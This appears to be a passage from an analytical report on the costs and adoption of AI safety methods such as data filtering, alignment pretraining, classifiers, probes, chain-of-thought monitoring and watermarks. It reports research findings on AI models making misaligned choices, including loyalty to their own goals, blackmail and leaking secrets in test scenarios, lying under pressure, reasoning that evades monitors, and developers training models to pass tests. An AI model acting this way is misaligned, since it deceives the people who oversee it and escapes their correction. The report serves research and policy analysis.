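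The sacrifice may also have been small. Constantin reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of programming agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%, so customers who wanted a programming assistant had little reason to choose a competing model. Without a score for the unfiltered version on the same test, however, it isn't possible to tell whether the removals harmed programming ability.

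The safety gain was also modest. The released model failed twice as many hacking tasks as the unfiltered version, but it still solved four in five. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%, so the removals took K3.1 Pro from above that rival to below it. This fits Moonshot's stated aim, but an attacker could download the stronger DeepSeek model instead. Because Moonshot removed material only from the later stages of training, its model may also be easier to retrain for hacking than O'Brien and colleagues' models were for biology.

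K3.1 Pro is a counterexample to the idea that developers adopt only methods that improve their products. But its developer kept most of the capability it was restricting, so the case provides little evidence about whether developers would accept a method that greatly reduced capability.

### Adding examples of well-behaved AI

*Alignment pretraining* adds material to the training data instead of removing it. Pretraining data includes many texts about AI, including science fiction about machines that turn on people, and models may learn to act like the AI systems in those texts. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Geodesic Research tried to counter this by adding synthetic articles, stories and papers in which an AI faces a temptation and behaves well.

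The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, using these documents for about 1% of the training text. They then gave each model short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model designs its own successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the model's own.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
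| Examples of badly behaved AI added | 51% |
| Examples of well-behaved AI added | 9% |

The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the test, which might have made the test too easy. But misaligned choices still fell from 40% to 6% on a second set of questions with no matching documents. The benefit also remained after post-training. When both models were instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one trained with good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one.

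Choosing between two written options is a weak test of safety. It measures how a model predicts an AI assistant would behave, but a more capable system that can act on its own might behave differently. The models were also far smaller than leading ones, and the study didn't include the reasoning training that leading developers now use.

The average score on seven ability tests fell from 49% to 45% when the researchers added the examples throughout pretraining, and to 47% when they added them only near the end. With examples throughout, the score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 66% to 55%, while the score for following instructions didn't change. The researchers couldn't repeat runs to see how much scores vary by chance, because each run took about 20,000 hours of chip time.

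Adding the examples late also takes much less training. A developer can train an existing model on another billion tokens (about 1/550 of the original training), half of them synthetic. After post-training, a model treated this way made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for one that had seen the examples throughout. Alignment pretraining therefore doesn't require a developer to train a new model from scratch, as filtering does.

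The researchers claim that developers are more likely to adopt simple, low-tax methods. This matches the threshold rule, but their experiments only compare models and contain no data on which methods developers adopt.

Circuit breaking suggests that developers won't necessarily adopt a safety method just because it does little harm to performance. O'Brien and colleagues found that it had about as little effect on general ability as filtering did, yet in early 2025 Huang and colleagues listed it among the alternatives that industry had not widely adopted. They cited no survey to support this, and developers may have had other objections, such as how easily further training removes the protection.

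A proper test of the claim would compare the measured effects of many methods on performance with a record of which developers use each one. Researchers have begun to publish these measurements, but the record of use is harder to get because developers seldom describe their training data in enough detail for outsiders to tell whether the developers filter it thoroughly or add examples of well-behaved AI.

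## AI safety methods applied while a model runs: their cost and their adoption

A developer pays for safety training once per model, but it pays on every request for a safeguard that works while the model runs. Developers call the computing that answers requests *inference*, and a safeguard's *overhead* is the extra computing it needs. Some safeguards also delay answers or refuse harmless requests, and customers notice both immediately. But a developer can switch on most of these safeguards for all its customers at once, as Cloudflare did with encryption.

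### Classifiers that screen requests and answers

A *classifier* is a model that sorts text into categories, in this case harmful and harmless. Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop people from using its Claude models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company writes rules in ordinary language and trains the classifiers on synthetic examples generated from those rules. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most strictly controlled chemicals.

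The classifiers are separate from the main model and leave its parameters unchanged. A developer who relies on them can avoid the loss of reasoning ability that safety training sometimes causes, but has to pay to run the classifiers as well as the main model.

According to Anthropic's announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an early prototype of the classifiers refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing. In the research paper of the same name, Sharma and colleagues (2025) reduced the computing partly by building the classifiers from a smaller Claude model. The improved version increased the computing needed for inference by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. With so few cases, the true increase could easily be 50% smaller or larger.

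Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, write that these costs limited how practical the system was to deploy. They compared it with three later designs, setting the computing cost of the old system at 100:

| Design | Computing cost | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
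| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Screening the request and answer together was more accurate but cost 50% more. Cunningham and colleagues then put a smaller classifier in front, which passed about 10% of the traffic to the larger one. If the larger classifier costs 3 units per request and the smaller one costs 1, the average cost falls from 3 to 1 + (0.1 × 3) = 1.3. Newer models and more efficient software saved even more, cutting the larger classifier's own cost to about a third of what it had been.

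The last design replaced the small classifier with a *probe*, which reads the main model's internal activity. This design passed on about 5.5% of traffic. Anthropic says it adds roughly 1% to inference costs, compared with about 24% for the old system.

Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% of requests to 0.05%, but the 0.38% is the 2025 estimate for the old design. When Cunningham and colleagues measured that design, it refused 0.073% of requests, so the drop was closer to a third. The design that uses the least compute also refused more requests than the one before it, about 0.05% instead of 0.036%. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the share of requests that were harmless but refused would be lower.

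### What the overhead costs

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on inference. A safeguard with a 20% overhead costs $200 million a year, and one with a 1% overhead costs $10 million. If managers think the safeguard is worth $50 million a year to the company, because it makes a scandal or a lawsuit less likely, they will reject the first and adopt the second. In the threshold rule, c is 200 for the first safeguard and 10 for the second, and g is 0 for both.

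The true cost may be higher when chips are scarce. A developer whose chips are all busy can't simply buy 20% more computing, so it has to serve fewer customers. With a 20% overhead, the same chips can handle 83% as many requests (1 ÷ 1.2), compared with 99% for a 1% overhead.

A developer can also limit the cost by screening only its most dangerous models. If those models account for a tenth of the $1 billion, a 20% overhead costs $20 million, and the managers in the example would accept it. We should therefore expect developers to use cheaper classifiers on more models and for more kinds of harm, even if they already used the expensive ones.

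### Probes that read a model's internal activity

As a language model works out what to write next, it produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. It normally uses them and then discards them. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The x terms are activations. The developer sets the weights w and the constant b by training the probe on examples of harmful and harmless text. If the score passes a threshold, the developer can refuse the request or check it more carefully.

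Probes need little extra computation because they use activations that the main model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Gemma 3, a family of models from Google. They assume that the 27-billion-parameter version has 46 layers, each producing 4,096 activations per token. A probe that uses all of these activations needs one multiplication and one addition for each, or about 377,000 operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

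*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of probes for Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The paper notes that checking every exchange with a second, equally capable model could double the cost of inference. The best probes made nearly as few errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

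Combining the probe with Flash worked at least as well as using either alone. The probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Flash. One combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the difference in errors was within the margin of uncertainty.

Wrongful refusals are a particular problem in cybersecurity, because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests and 6.7% of legitimate questions about security. Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% and 14.1%, respectively. Such a safeguard would therefore wrongly refuse a much larger share of a security company's requests than of a typical customer's.

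A false alarm rate of 0.7% is high when attacks are rare. If 100 of every million requests were attacks, the probe would flag about 7,000 harmless requests and catch at most 100 attacks. Kramár and colleagues therefore counted a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack when they set the threshold. Passing flagged requests to a second model also makes false alarms less harmful, since most customers never learn that the probe flagged their requests.

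Probes still take effort to develop. Training them on long documents of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much as training them on short ones. Kramár and colleagues avoided most of this expense by designing probes that can be trained on short requests but also work on long ones. In Leike's terms, they reduced the development tax as well as the performance tax.

### Did cheaper safeguards spread further?

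Google has put probes into the public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed the decision. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses a fast filter to find requests about high-risk topics such as biology, and runs a more expensive classifier only on those. So at least three leading developers have worked on ways to avoid examining every request with a large model, which suggests that cost is a serious obstacle to this kind of safeguard.

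It is harder to tell whether lower costs led to wider use. Anthropic tested its cheapest design on traffic to one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. Cunningham and colleagues call this a *shadow deployment*, which normally means a system examines real requests without controlling the answers. The test showed that the design was affordable, but not whether Anthropic then screened more models. We'd need to know what share of its traffic each developer screened before and after the cost fell.

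Developers may also screen more traffic as models become more dangerous, even if classifiers become no cheaper. Kramár and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that it couldn't rule out the need for stricter safeguards on a model that might significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain weapons. As models improve, more of them will raise this concern.

Classifiers and probes do not make a model more useful. They are stand-alone methods whose cost has fallen, like the sulfur scrubbers that Frey studied. But power companies installed scrubbers because the law limited their emissions, while AI developers seem to have adopted these safeguards largely because they were themselves concerned about misuse.

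### Readable reasoning

Developers wanted models to write out their reasoning because this helped the models solve hard problems, as it did in Huang and colleagues' tests. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

Written reasoning also has a safety benefit, because a person or another model can read it for signs that the system is cheating or planning something its users wouldn't want. This is useful for catching failures that don't show up in the final answer. Developers gained this ability as a by-product of making models more capable, so readable reasoning spread as fast as a performance improvement.

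Whether readable reasoning counts as a bundled method depends on the alternative. A model that writes out its reasoning is more capable and easier to monitor than one that answers immediately. But it performs no better than a model that reasons equally well without writing anything down, and it takes longer to answer. Readable reasoning therefore offers a private gain only as long as models need to write in order to reason well.

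Developers can keep more of a model's reasoning visible by using more computing power. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, found that longer written reasoning is generally easier to monitor. A developer could replace a large model that reasons briefly with an equally capable smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model would be easier to monitor but would use more computing power overall.

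Suppose a large model uses 4 units of computing per token and writes 1,000 tokens, for a total of 4,000 units. A small model uses 1 unit per token but needs 5,000 tokens to reach the same answer, for a total of 5,000 units. The small model's overhead is 25%, about the same as for the first Constitutional Classifiers. It would add $250 million to an annual inference bill of $1 billion. Customers might also have to wait longer for each answer, and the developer would have to pay for a monitor to read the extra text.

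This choice is becoming more important. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) drew on 25 interviews with experts for *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report on how people's ability to audit, monitor and investigate AI systems might weaken. In December 2026, the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that other methods can't yet fully replace it.

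OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) found that models' ability to reason without writing their reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Developers improve pretraining because it makes models better at almost everything. They are therefore likely to weaken chain-of-thought monitoring without deciding to, and preserving it may require them to accept a disadvantage that rivals avoid.

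### Watermarks in generated text

A *watermark* is a hidden pattern in text that lets someone with the right key estimate whether a particular AI system wrote it. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", which the model might continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally, a random number determines the choice. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding words determine it instead. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether they fit the pattern.

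Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts. Suppose ordinary text agrees with the key in half of these free choices and watermarked text in 60%. After 100 choices, ordinary text would agree about 50 times, give or take 5, and watermarked text about 60 times, so the two would often be hard to tell apart. After 400 choices, ordinary text would agree about 200 times, give or take 10, and watermarked text about 240 times, which makes them easier to tell apart. Text with few free choices, such as mathematics or computer code, carries a weaker watermark.

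Watermarking adds very little to the cost of running a model. Anthropic says its watermark has a negligible effect on speed and adds no tokens, so the price of using Claude stays the same. It is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Google tested SynthID-Text by giving some Gemini users watermarked answers, and found no statistically significant difference in how often users rated answers good or bad.

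Critics argue that any influence on a model's choice of words must make its writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice on marking AI content, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, which is why the drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

### Why OpenAI held back

By August 2024, OpenAI had had a text watermarking system ready for about a year but had not yet used it, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarized by The Decoder (2024). Search Engine Journal reports that internal documents described the system as 99.9% effective, though OpenAI also had technical concerns. In a company survey, almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use the service less if it added watermarks.

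In another survey OpenAI commissioned, however, people worldwide supported a tool for detecting AI text by four to one, according to the Journal's report, quoted in Willison (2024). This is an externality, because teachers and readers would benefit from knowing where a text came from, but some people who pay for ChatGPT would prefer them not to know.

For OpenAI, the main cost of a watermark was probably lost business. Suppose a company earns $1 billion a year, and the 30% of customers who dislike watermarks each spend a tenth less. The company loses $30 million, even if the watermark needs no extra computing. Customers may not do what they say in surveys, but managers had to decide before they could see what customers did.

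The loss would also depend on whether competitors use watermarks. A customer who dislikes watermarks can avoid them by switching chatbots only if another chatbot doesn't use them. If every developer added watermarks at the same time, each would lose fewer customers than if it went first. Some economists defend environmental standards by pointing to the same coordination failure.

OpenAI was more willing to mark images than text. It began adding signed information about origin to pictures from DALL·E 3, its image generator, before the EU required it. Customers may have objected less to marked images than to marked essays. But images are also easier to mark, since people often rewrite or translate text for innocent reasons, so we can't attribute the whole difference to customers' preferences.

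### The EU's marking duty

The EU now requires companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the requirement took effect on August 2, 2026 for systems that entered the market on or after that date. Companies with older systems had until December 2, 2026. An amendment to the AI Act, published only in late July, set the later date (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)).

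Anthropic and OpenAI both announced text watermarks within about two months of the August date and gave the law as their reason. Anthropic says that around 190 organizations signed the EU's code of practice. According to a Politico article that Uuk cites, developers' earlier efforts to mark content were largely voluntary.

Anthropic and OpenAI applied the rule differently. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. OpenAI chose to mark eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, only in the EU. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the watermark is off by default for companies building on OpenAI's models, but they can turn it on anywhere.

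OpenAI's decision is unusually good evidence that the law caused adoption. The company has the same technology and much the same product inside and outside the EU, but marks text by default only where the law requires it. OpenAI says in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* that text watermarking still has significant limitations. Those limitations may explain its caution, but they also apply in the EU.

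Anthropic's decision suggests that a regional rule can spread a stand-alone method far beyond that region when a company finds it easier to treat all customers alike. This approach may not last, since Anthropic says it will continue to look at others.

Google is an exception. By 2024, two years before the EU required them, it was already testing watermarks with Gemini users, although they offered no obvious gain in performance. It has since built SynthID into Gemini's main systems and released the text version to other developers (InfoQ (2026)). Google may have expected regulation, or it may have worried less about losing customers.

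Watermarks also cause problems for people who use AI legitimately. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that a check might detect Claude's mark in text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread or translated. OpenAI aims for a false alarm rate of 1%, so a teacher who checked 1,000 essays written without AI could expect about 10 false alarms. At that rate, Rijo reports, OpenAI's detector finds the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. Partly because of these errors, OpenAI is limiting the detector to approved researchers and expert organizations for now.

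### Comparing the methods

The table below compares these safeguards with the training methods from the previous section. The last column covers only EU rules that specifically require the method. EU law also requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce serious risks, but mostly lets them choose how.

| Method | Effect on the developer | Known users | Specific EU duty |
|---|---|---|---|
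| Human feedback for helpfulness | Much more useful answers | Most leading developers | No |
| Refusal training | Can weaken reasoning and cause wrongful refusals | Common, including DeepSeek | No |
| Refusal training with corrected steps | Small average loss of ability, more wrongful refusals | None confirmed | No |
| Filtering training data | Less knowledge of the filtered subject, little other loss | OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Moonshot | No |
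| Adding examples of well-behaved AI | Loss of 2–4 points on ability tests | None confirmed | No |
| Circuit breaking | Little general loss | Not widely used in early 2025 | No |
| Screening classifiers | 23.7% more computing in 2025, about 1% in 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | No |
| Probes | Almost no extra computing | Google, and Anthropic in a trial | No |
| Readable reasoning | Better answers to hard problems, more computing per answer | OpenAI, DeepSeek and others | No |
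| Text watermarks | Negligible computing, possible loss of customers | Google, Anthropic, OpenAI in the EU | Yes, since August 2026 |

Only two of these ten methods, human feedback and written reasoning, clearly make the product better. Both spread widely, as we'd expect if private gain drives adoption. But developers adopted them mainly to build more capable models, and would probably have done so even if neither had any effect on safety. Two methods are also a very small sample, particularly when the same few companies account for most of the table.

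Several of the other eight methods spread without a performance gain. The most important of these is refusal training, which is common even though it can make a model worse. Moonshot deliberately gave up some of its model's hacking ability. Google adopted text watermarks before the EU's marking requirement took effect, and developers are paying for classifiers and probes that customers will notice only when something goes wrong.

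The case of circuit breaking suggests that low cost doesn't guarantee adoption either. OpenAI's watermark was also cheap to run, but the company left it unused for years. OpenAI's fear of losing customers helps explain the delay, which is a reason to include more than computing when estimating a method's cost.

The stand-alone methods that developers adopted voluntarily mostly address harms that could embarrass the developer, such as a chatbot helping someone plan an attack. These methods also tend to be cheap, or to have become cheaper. A developer might still refuse a method that cost 20% of its inference budget and protected only outsiders, but the table contains no clear test of this.

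The table also doesn't show how quickly each method spread, because developers choose which safeguards to announce, and few say when they started using one or what share of traffic it covers. OpenAI could provide some small but useful evidence by publishing how many of the companies that build on its models turn the watermark on where no law requires it. Those companies are choosing whether to use a stand-alone method that costs them almost no money and causes almost no loss of speed.

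## When the performance gain spreads and the safety gain does not

More firms can adopt a safety method without any reduction in harm. Bundled methods are especially prone to this, because the performance gain gives firms a reason to keep using them even if the safety gain shrinks or disappears.

### Diesel cars

Diesel's share of the European car market rose from 10% in 1990 to over 50% in 2000, after Volkswagen introduced its TDI engine, according to *Innovation, Emissions Policy, and Competitive Advantage* (Miravete, Moral and Thurk, 2015). The published version, *Fuel taxation, emissions policy, and competitive advantage* (2018), found that European carmakers earned significant profits from diesels because of favorable fuel taxes and lenient limits on nitrogen oxides.

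Diesel engines use less fuel than gasoline engines, so they emit less carbon dioxide. But they burn fuel with excess air, and the oxygen left in the exhaust stops a three-way catalytic converter from removing nitrogen oxides. Carmakers need other equipment. One device traps the nitrogen oxides, and the engine has to burn extra fuel from time to time to clear it. Another injects a urea solution into the exhaust, and its tank takes up space. Cutting nitrogen oxides therefore makes diesels more expensive or less attractive to drivers.

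The United States introduced much stricter limits, which carmakers had to meet in full by the 2007 model year. Volkswagen admitted in its plea agreement with the US Department of Justice that its engineering supervisors had realized they couldn't design a diesel that would both meet the new limits and attract enough American buyers. Their staff instead wrote software that recognized the official test's standard driving pattern, ran the emission controls properly during the test, and cut them back on the road. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States and advertised them as "clean diesel".

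*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) measured the gap by driving three diesel cars with portable instruments on board. CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University center that ran the study, later identified the cars.

| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the US limit | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15–35 times | About half the limit |
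| Volkswagen Passat | 5–20 times | Just over a third of the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit, but about 10 times on hills | Not tested |

A car that just meets the limit emits about 0.9 kilograms of nitrogen oxides over 20,000 kilometers. At the rates in the table, the Jetta would emit 13–30 kilograms.

Volkswagen later weakened the controls further. Parts began to fail in some cars around 2012, and engineers suspected that running in test mode was straining the exhaust system. According to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the engineers changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only after detecting a test. They told regulators that the update would improve emissions.

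The gap between laboratory and road extended beyond Volkswagen. ICCT, the research group that commissioned the West Virginia study, reports that diesel cars and vans emitted an average of 2.3 times the limit on the road after passing in the laboratory. *Colluding against Environmental Regulation* (Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies three German carmakers that agreed to make their emission controls less effective. By breaking the rules together, the companies lowered the penalties each could expect. Carmakers and car buyers gained, but the extra pollution made society as a whole €1.57–5.57 billion worse off. Buyers would therefore have had little reason to object to the weaker controls even if they had known about them.

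AI developers could also keep the performance gain without the safety gain, because the safety examples are a small part of a post-training recipe and developers can delete them. Many safety tests are public, so a developer can train a model for the test, much as Volkswagen designed its software around a published driving pattern.

Partial safety may be better than none. Even the two Volkswagens stayed well below the limits for carbon monoxide and, on most routes, for unburned fuel. The benefit depends on what buyers would have driven otherwise. A Jetta with weak controls might be cleaner than an old diesel with none, but it emitted far more nitrogen oxides than a gasoline car that met the limit. Some buyers presumably chose the Jetta over such a car because of the "clean diesel" advertising.

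### The rebound effect

A method can also work as promised but prevent less harm than expected. If it makes a technology cheaper to use, people may use the technology more, which cancels part of the reduction in harm. This is called the *rebound effect*. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient engines would increase Britain's total use of coal.

If a method cuts the harm from each use by a share h, and use rises by a share u, then

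new total harm = old total harm × (1 − h) × (1 + u)

With a 30% cut in harm per use and a 20% rise in use, total harm is 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 of its old level, a fall of 16%. The rebound cancels 14 of the expected 30 percentage points, or 47%. The benefit disappears when u = h/(1 − h), where h is the fractional cut in harm per use and u is the fractional rise in use. This break-even rise is about 43% for a 30% cut, 11% for a 10% cut, and 900% (a tenfold increase in use) for a 90% cut.

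A stand-alone method doesn't make the product cheaper, so it shouldn't cause this kind of rebound. If it cut harm per use by 20%, it would prevent more harm at each firm than the bundled method in the example. But the bundled method could still prevent more harm overall if more firms adopted it. Among 100 similar firms, total harm would fall by 12.8% if 80 adopted the bundled method and by 8% if 40 adopted the stand-alone one.

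Estimates of rebound in energy use depend on what researchers count. *Direct* rebound is extra use of the same service, such as more driving in a car that uses less fuel. UKERC's *The Rebound Effect* (2007), a British review of the evidence, estimates that it cancels less than 30% of the expected energy savings in home heating, cooling and driving in rich countries. *Economy-wide* rebound also includes effects on other goods and industries, as *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?* explains. It is much harder to measure, but *Energy Efficiency and Economy-wide Rebound Effects* concludes that it may cancel more than half of the expected savings.

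Most of the evidence on AI concerns electricity. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) reports that data centers' workload grew by 340% while their energy use grew by 20–70%. By these figures, each unit of work needed 61–73% less energy, but total energy use still rose. Rebound doesn't explain all of that rise, because people would have wanted more computing even without the efficiency gain. In a simulation in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), halving the price of AI more than doubled its use, but that result depends on the model's assumptions about customers.

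No known study measures how much more people use an AI system once it becomes safer or more reliable. The kind of use may matter as much as the amount. A company might let a more reliable AI agent make payments without a person checking them, so each remaining mistake would cost more. If harm per mistake rose by 20% in the example above, total harm would be 0.7 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.008 times its old level, and the benefit would be gone.

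Extra use can also be good when the safety check itself becomes cheaper. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) suggests that organizations will run many more AI evaluations as the cost falls, provided they have a use for them and other costs, such as reviewing the results, don't dominate. It warns that routine evaluations could become abundant while high-stakes ones remain scarce.

In energy studies, rebound is usually below 100%, so efficiency gains usually reduce total energy use compared with what it would have been. If AI behaves similarly, rebound would reduce the safety benefit of a bundled method but seldom justify rejecting the method. The main exceptions would be methods with a small safety gain and a large effect on price or trust.

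### Safety scores that track capability

Sometimes there is little separate safety gain to spread, because the "safety" improvement is mostly a general improvement in capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting progress in capability as progress in safety, and it tests how easily common benchmarks allow this.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning:

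capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is the model's result on one test, measured in standard deviations above or below the average model. The weights w capture as much of the variation among models as a single number can, about 71%. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse. They counted any correlation below 40% as low.

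| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, as a test bed for supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving helpful answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
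| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behavior in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks studied correlated closely with model capability. A developer could therefore raise its TruthfulQA score by training a larger model and then announce that the model was safer.

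How researchers calculate a calibration score can determine how closely it tracks accuracy. A model is *well calibrated* if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another measure, root-mean-square calibration error, had only 20.1%. The Brier score also rewards being right more often. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. But the first gets a penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, while the second gets only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

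Later studies have mostly supported the distinction between what a model knows and how it behaves. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tested whether models lie under pressure. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (a correlation of −59.9%). *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 10% between general capability and safe behavior.

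Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. More knowledgeable models tended to complete more tasks (a correlation of 60%) but were also more likely to choose blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −44% with safety). The second correlation weakened to −16% when the researchers added newer models, so it may not be a general pattern. They also tested 21 models on R-Judge, a benchmark that asks whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe, and found that answering "unsafe" every time scored higher than five of them.

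*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more closely related to capability than to scores on other benchmarks with the same label. But on privacy and unsafe behavior, the more capable models did worse. Refusal benchmarks measured something distinct from capability, but models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often.

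One of the bias tests, BBQ, shows how the confusion arises. A question might describe Maria and John going to the gym together, then ask which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly, so better reasoning raises the score. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result developers report for new commercial models.

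A safety gain that comes from greater capability can still be real. A model that repeats fewer medical myths misleads fewer people, whatever the reason for the improvement. Ren and colleagues accept this, and argue that researchers should work on problems that making models larger won't solve. But the same increase in capability can make a model more useful to someone building a weapon, so a higher TruthfulQA score doesn't show that total risk has fallen.

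Researchers also can't determine a particular method's effect from a correlation across models. They need to compare the safety score after applying the method with the score they'd expect from a model of the same capability. If a method raises a truthfulness score from 60 to 65, and the accompanying rise in capability would normally bring it to 64, only 1 point of the gain is extra safety.

### Safety that expires

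A by-product of one design can disappear when developers move to a better one. Readable reasoning, for example, may disappear as models learn to solve hard problems without writing out the steps.

Limited knowledge also made early language models safer without any effort by developers, because the models couldn't give much help to someone making a biological weapon. The WMDP results show this protection disappearing as models became more capable. Developers who want to restore it have to use stand-alone methods, such as filtering dangerous material from the training data.

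How long a protection lasts can matter more than how strong it is at first. If an activity causes 100 units of harm a year, a safety by-product that prevents 30% of that harm for three years prevents 90 units in total. A stand-alone method that prevents 10% but survives every redesign for ten years prevents 100 units.

A temporary safety gain still prevents harm while it lasts and gives researchers time to develop more durable protection. They can use that time only if they notice the protection weakening. Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking safety benchmarks whenever developers introduce new training techniques, because a benchmark that measured a distinct safety problem in older models may measure only capability in newer ones.

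## What this implies for choosing safety research

People who fund AI safety research have to compare projects that differ both in how much protection they offer and in how many developers would use the results. A simple rule combines the two:

value = E × (A₁ − A₀) − H

E is the reduction in harm if every developer used the method. A₁ is the share of developers who will use it if the funder pays for the research. A₀, the *counterfactual adoption*, is the share who would use it even without that funding. H is the harm from any general AI capability that the research adds as a side effect.

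The table applies the rule to four projects, with invented numbers and arbitrary units of harm.

| Project | E | A₀ | A₁ | H | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundled method that most developers would have used anyway | 2 | 80% | 90% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Same method, if few would have used it otherwise | 2 | 20% | 90% | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| New stand-alone method | 5 | 0% | 10% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Research that makes the stand-alone method cheaper | 5 | 10% | 50% | 0 | 2.0 |

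The bundled method reaches 90% of developers but is worth the least, because only a tenth of them adopted it because of the research. The stand-alone method is worth five times as much, even though nine in ten developers don't use it. Making the stand-alone method cheaper is worth the most, but someone has to invent it first, so the inventor deserves part of the credit.

A funder also has to divide the value of the research by its cost. If making the method cheaper is worth four times as much as inventing it but also costs four times as much, the two projects are equally good uses of money.

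### What decides the ranking

The share of developers who would have used a method anyway matters most for bundled methods. With the numbers above, the bundled method beats the new stand-alone one only if that share is below 60%. Developers constantly measure how fast and capable their models are, so they would probably find most methods with a large, obvious gain. By contrast, most untrained brick makers in Bangladesh passed up a method that would have saved them money. A funder should therefore look for bundled methods that developers are likely to overlook, perhaps because the gain appears only after months of engineering.

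The table probably overstates the value of the bundled method that few developers would have used otherwise, because it keeps H at 0.1 whether the research raises adoption by 10 percentage points or 70. If the harm comes from developers using the method to build more capable models, H should rise with adoption, to 0.7, which lowers the project's value from 1.3 to 0.7.

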